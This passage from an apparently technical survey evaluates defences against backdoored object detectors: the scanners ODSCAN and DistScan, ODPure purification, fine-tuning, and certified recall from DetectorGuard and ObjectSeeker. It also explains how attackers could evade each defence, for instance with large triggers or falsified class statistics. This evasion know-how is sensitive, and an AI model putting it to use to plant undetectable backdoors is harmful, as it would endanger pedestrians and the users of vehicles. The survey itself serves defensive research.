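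A scanner must also distinguish a planted trigger from an adversarial patch, because some patterns fool even a clean detector. Cheng and colleagues found natural patches that succeeded more than 50% of the time. ODSCAN therefore reports a backdoor only if the pattern it recovers succeeds at least 60% of the time and the detector gives the new label with a confidence of at least 0.8. A stricter rule would cause fewer false alarms but miss more backdoors.

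ODSCAN caught 95.35% of the backdoored detectors in its main test and wrongly flagged 5.88% of the clean ones. The false alarm rate was as high as 18.75% for SSD models trained on synthetic traffic scenes. These figures again combine several attacks. The most relevant result for disappearance is from the tenth round of TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition organised by the US research agency IARPA, because that round had only misclassification and disappearance triggers. ODSCAN came second there with an AUROC of 0.951, behind an entry with 0.963. In round 13, which had more kinds of attack and detector, it came first with 0.926, and the next best entry scored 0.763. A scan in that round took about seven minutes.

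Both scanners need the detector's weights, so a customer who only sends pictures to an online service cannot use either scanner. Both also depend on the trigger being a small patch. ODSCAN also assumes that a trigger works only near the object it affects. That is reasonable for a sticker on a sign, but not for Blinding, whose trigger is meant to work from anywhere in the picture.

### Reading the candidates before duplicates are removed

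*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents DistScan, which looks for a backdoor's side effect on ordinary pictures instead of searching for the trigger. A detector normally learns how common each class is in its training data, and the classes of its candidate detections roughly follow those proportions. Planting a backdoor distorts the proportions among the candidates. For example, an attack that hides people makes "person" rarer among them even when no trigger is present.

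DistScan runs the detector on clean pictures, collects the candidates before non-maximum suppression, and drops those that score below 0.0005. It counts the rest by class and compares the proportions B with the proportions R in the training data, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS = ½ D(B, M) + ½ D(R, M), where M = (B + R) / 2

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the planner-based measure PKL also uses. Suppose the training data is 60% people and 40% cars. If a clean detector's candidates are 58% people and 42% cars, the divergence is about 0.0002. If a backdoor shifts them to 40% people and 60% cars, it rises to about 0.02, a hundred times larger. DistScan flags any detector whose divergence exceeds a chosen threshold.

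Wang and colleagues tested DistScan on detectors with the Blinding attack. They compared it with ODSCAN and module inconsistency analysis (MIA). *Towards Robust Object Detection* (Zhang, 2024) proposed MIA for both finding and removing backdoors. MIA checks whether the region proposal network and the classifier disagree about the same regions, so it applies only to two-stage detectors. Each row of the table covers 18 backdoored and 18 clean detectors.

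| Pictures and detector | Caught by DistScan | Clean detectors flagged by DistScan | Caught by MIA | Caught by ODSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, YOLOv5 | 18 | 0 | Not applicable | 0 |
| PASCAL VOC, Faster R-CNN | 18 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| COCO, YOLOv5 | 18 | 1 | Not applicable | 0 |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 16 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

In these tests, neither MIA nor ODSCAN flagged any clean detectors, but ODSCAN also missed every backdoored one. Wang and colleagues explain that Blinding has no single victim class for ODSCAN to search for. They add that ODSCAN's search assumes a patch of one solid colour and fails when the trigger's size, shape and style are all unknown. In the ODSCAN paper, Cheng and colleagues used it to recover a traffic-sign pattern, but they gave it the correct target class.

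DistScan's results are impressive but probably somewhat optimistic. For each method, Wang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the same detectors they were testing. A buyer with one suspicious detector cannot do that, although Wang and colleagues also describe a way to set the threshold using only clean detectors. DistScan raised no false alarms on 18 clean detectors, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 15% (0.85^18 ≈ 0.05). The tests also included only very strong backdoors, which gave an mAP below 0.05 when the trigger was present. A backdoor that hid 60% of signs would have been excluded, and it might be harder to detect.

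With Faster R-CNN, accuracy depends heavily on the cut-off for candidate scores. On COCO, raising the cut-off from 0.0005 to 0.001 reduced accuracy against Blinding from 94.44% to 86.11%, and average accuracy over three attacks from 95.37% to 67.59%. Faster R-CNN also needed cropped pictures of single objects, because whole scenes worked much worse.

In a broader test that included Chan and colleagues' disappearance attack and the detectors YOLOv8 and DETR, DistScan had an average AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.73 for MIA and 0.58 for ODSCAN. These averages again cover several kinds of attack.

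DistScan does not need the weights, but it needs the number of training objects in each class. A buyer would often have to get these numbers from the seller, who may be the attacker. A dishonest seller could change the numbers to match the backdoored detector's candidates, or add a training penalty that keeps the candidates close to the true class proportions.

### Cleaning the picture

A run-time check can reject a suspicious picture, but it cannot say where the hidden pedestrian is. A purification defence tries to destroy the trigger so that the detector finds the pedestrian again. ODPure, which Zeng and colleagues published in September 2026, does this in three steps:

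1. It makes 45 damaged copies of the picture, using 15 kinds of damage at three strengths. The kinds include blur, noise, artificial snow and heavy compression.
2. It repairs each copy with an image-restoration model trained on other pictures. The model tends to rebuild ordinary objects well and an unusual trigger less well.
3. It runs the detector on all 45 copies and groups boxes of the same class that lie close together. It discards groups of fewer than ten boxes and returns the highest-scoring box from each of the others.

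A hidden person therefore only has to reappear in about ten of the 45 copies. The variety helps because triggers react differently to different kinds of damage. Defocus blur badly disrupted the chessboard trigger, for example, but changing the contrast hardly affected it.

The table shows the percentage success rate of disappearance attacks before and after ODPure. The chessboard trigger was 29 pixels wide and the other two were 15.

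| Pictures and detector | Chessboard | Poké Ball | Plain white square |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, YOLOv5 | 96.5 → 20.8 | 98.5 → 35.1 | 71.1 → 44.0 |
| PASCAL VOC, Faster R-CNN | 69.3 → 18.9 | 57.7 → 17.8 | 49.9 → 24.4 |
| COCO, YOLOv5 | 99.9 → 25.4 | 99.5 → 26.2 | 96.1 → 56.4 |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 81.7 → 28.0 | 76.1 → 21.3 | 86.6 → 38.5 |

ODPure helps in every case, but the chessboard trigger still hides roughly a fifth to a quarter of its targets. Against triggers that create false objects, the same defence reduced the chessboard's success to zero. Disappearance is harder to undo because ODPure must recover a real object from damaged copies of the picture, whereas it can discard a false object as soon as too few copies contain it.

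The result for the plain white square is the most worrying, because anyone could make that trigger. It has no fine texture for blur or noise to destroy, and the restoration model may treat it as part of the scene. Zeng and colleagues state that ODPure reduces the success of this trigger by over 60%, but the reductions they report for disappearance are 38% to 56%.

The defence reduces accuracy only slightly, if at all. With the chessboard, mAP fell by one point for Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC and rose in the other three cases, by up to 5.1 points. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the restoration model also sharpens ordinary pictures. Because mAP averages over all classes, it is a poor measure of whether the detector finds the hidden people.

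All three steps contribute. In tests with YOLOv5 and the chessboard, the attack's success rate without the restoration step was 88.2% on PASCAL VOC and 94.5% on COCO. With blur as the only kind of damage, the rates were 37.4% and 30.0%. Picking one repaired copy at random instead of grouping the boxes gave 47.7% and 38.4%.

ODPure takes about 15 seconds per picture on a single graphics card, almost all of it for restoration. A car at 50 km/h would travel more than 200 metres in that time. Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend the current version for checking datasets and for audits after the fact, and expect faster restoration models to make it usable in vehicles.

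### Repairing the detector

An owner who suspects a backdoor can fine-tune the detector, which means training it a little further on clean images. Dunnett and colleagues fine-tuned detectors backdoored with BadDet+ on 50 or 100 clean images, and in most cases the attack's success rate stayed above 40%. Larger clean datasets did not reliably help either, since Chan and colleagues' chessboard trigger and the bear T-shirt both kept much of their effect after fine-tuning.

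The linear model from the BadDet+ theorem suggests why fine-tuning on clean data can leave the backdoor in place. Each training step changes the class weights in proportion to the features of the current picture. On a clean picture, the features that respond to the trigger are close to zero, so their weights barely change. Fine-tuning can still weaken the backdoor by changing earlier layers of the network, but nothing in the clean data directly trains the detector to recognise a person with a chessboard as a person.

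Training on correctly labelled pictures of objects with the trigger would teach the detector to detect them despite it, but the owner usually does not know the trigger. A scanner such as ODSCAN could supply an approximate copy when its search succeeds.

Another option is pruning, which removes parts of the network that are rarely active on clean pictures. Chan and colleagues argue that pruning a detector requires a lot of training and that the owner needs triggered pictures to tell whether it has worked. Pruning can also reduce accuracy on clean pictures.

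### Certified recall

The tests so far measure how a defence performs against particular triggers. A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch within a stated size and set of positions can hide a particular object. The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence and prints any pattern on the patch.

certified recall = objects for which the proof succeeds / all real objects

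Suppose a set of pictures contains 100 pedestrians, the detector normally finds 90, and the proof succeeds for 30 of those. Recall is 0.9 and certified recall is 0.3. An attacker might be able to hide the other 60, since the proof does not rule this out, but it does not show that such an attack exists. Certified recall is therefore a lower limit on recall under attack, while an experiment with one patch gives an upper limit, because a better patch might hide more.

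Xiang and Mittal (2021) introduced the first general defence of this kind for detectors in *DetectorGuard*. It deals with the missing box by adding a second program that looks for objects independently:

1. An ordinary detector returns its boxes.
2. A separate network examines small windows across the picture and marks where it finds signs of any object. Each of its internal features depends on only a small area, so a small patch can corrupt only a few of them, and the network limits how much those few can affect the result.
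3. DetectorGuard compares the two outputs. If an ordinary box covers the marked area, it accepts the box. If a cluster of marks has no box, it raises an alert.

To certify a pedestrian, DetectorGuard considers every allowed patch position and assumes the attacker controls all the features the patch can reach. If enough marks always remain to form a cluster, either the detector returns the pedestrian or the system raises an alert.

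Xiang and Mittal report that this design reduces normal performance by less than 1%. If the second network misses an object, the detector's own box is kept, so the main risk is a false alert. But an alert does not replace the missing box, and the car still has to respond without information about what is in the road.

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) can restore the missing box. It draws evenly spaced horizontal and vertical lines across the picture. For each line, it makes two copies of the picture, each with a different side of the line blacked out. With 30 lines in each direction, this makes 120 copies. An ordinary detector then runs on the original and all the copies. If a box from a copy lies mostly inside a box from the original, ObjectSeeker ignores it, since the detector has already found that object. It groups the remaining boxes and adds one from each group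 to the output.

The proof works because a copy with the whole patch blacked out is identical to the same copy of the unattacked picture, so the detector's output on it cannot change, whatever the attacker prints. The evaluator therefore needs only the clean picture. For each allowed patch position, the evaluator looks for a copy that blacks out the whole patch and in which the detector still finds the pedestrian. If such a copy exists for every position, ObjectSeeker certifies the pedestrian.

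Both papers report certified recall separately for patches far from the object, close to it and over it. The last case is hardest, and the geometry of ObjectSeeker shows why. If the patch is far away, a line can separate it from the pedestrian, who stays fully visible. If it is close, the nearest line may cut off part of the pedestrian. Suppose instead that a pedestrian 200 pixels tall holds a patch covering the rows from 60 to 92 pixels below the top of the head. Blacking out everything down to the patch's lower edge leaves at most the bottom 108 pixels, and blacking out everything from its upper edge down leaves at most the top 60. Vertical lines would leave a narrow strip on one side. The detector has to recognise the pedestrian from one of these parts, and do the same for every other position of the patch.

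The certified box may also cover only the visible part of the pedestrian. ObjectSeeker can therefore evaluate a box by how much of it lies on the real object instead of by IoU. A car can infer from a box around someone's legs that something is there, but it may get the height and distance wrong.

ObjectSeeker raised certified recall by roughly 10 to 40 percentage points over DetectorGuard, or two to six times, and lost about 1% in normal performance. Since recall cannot exceed 100%, a sixfold increase is possible only where DetectorGuard had certified fewer than 17% of the objects. To achieve this improvement, ObjectSeeker has to run the detector on every copy of every picture.

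More recent adversarial training for detectors, such as PBCAT, aims to make attacks succeed less often in practice but does not prove that an attack will fail on a given object. The certificates cover only patches of limited size, whereas the most successful recent patterns cover most of a person's clothes.

### Why the proofs do not cover tampered training

Both proofs assume that the attacker controls only the pixels inside the patch, and that the trained networks are fixed and have not been tampered with. An attacker who plants a trigger can choose one too large to fit in a small patch, such as a T-shirt, an umbrella held overhead or a faint pattern across the whole picture. In ObjectSeeker, every copy of the picture in which the person is visible might then also contain enough of the trigger to hide them.

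ObjectSeeker's argument about identical copies does not depend on how the detector learned its weights, so it also applies to a backdoored detector whose trigger is a small sticker. If an evaluator uses that detector to certify an object in a particular clean picture, adding a sticker of the permitted size and position cannot hide the object.

But nobody can certify in advance every scene a car will meet. Certified recall is measured on a set of test pictures, and an operator has to assume that the detector will do about as well on new ones. An attacker who controls the training can break that assumption. The detector could behave normally on every test picture, including the blacked-out copies, but fail whenever a certain kind of clothing or vehicle appears. In DetectorGuard, the attacker might also tamper with the second network so that it fails to mark the same objects the detector misses.
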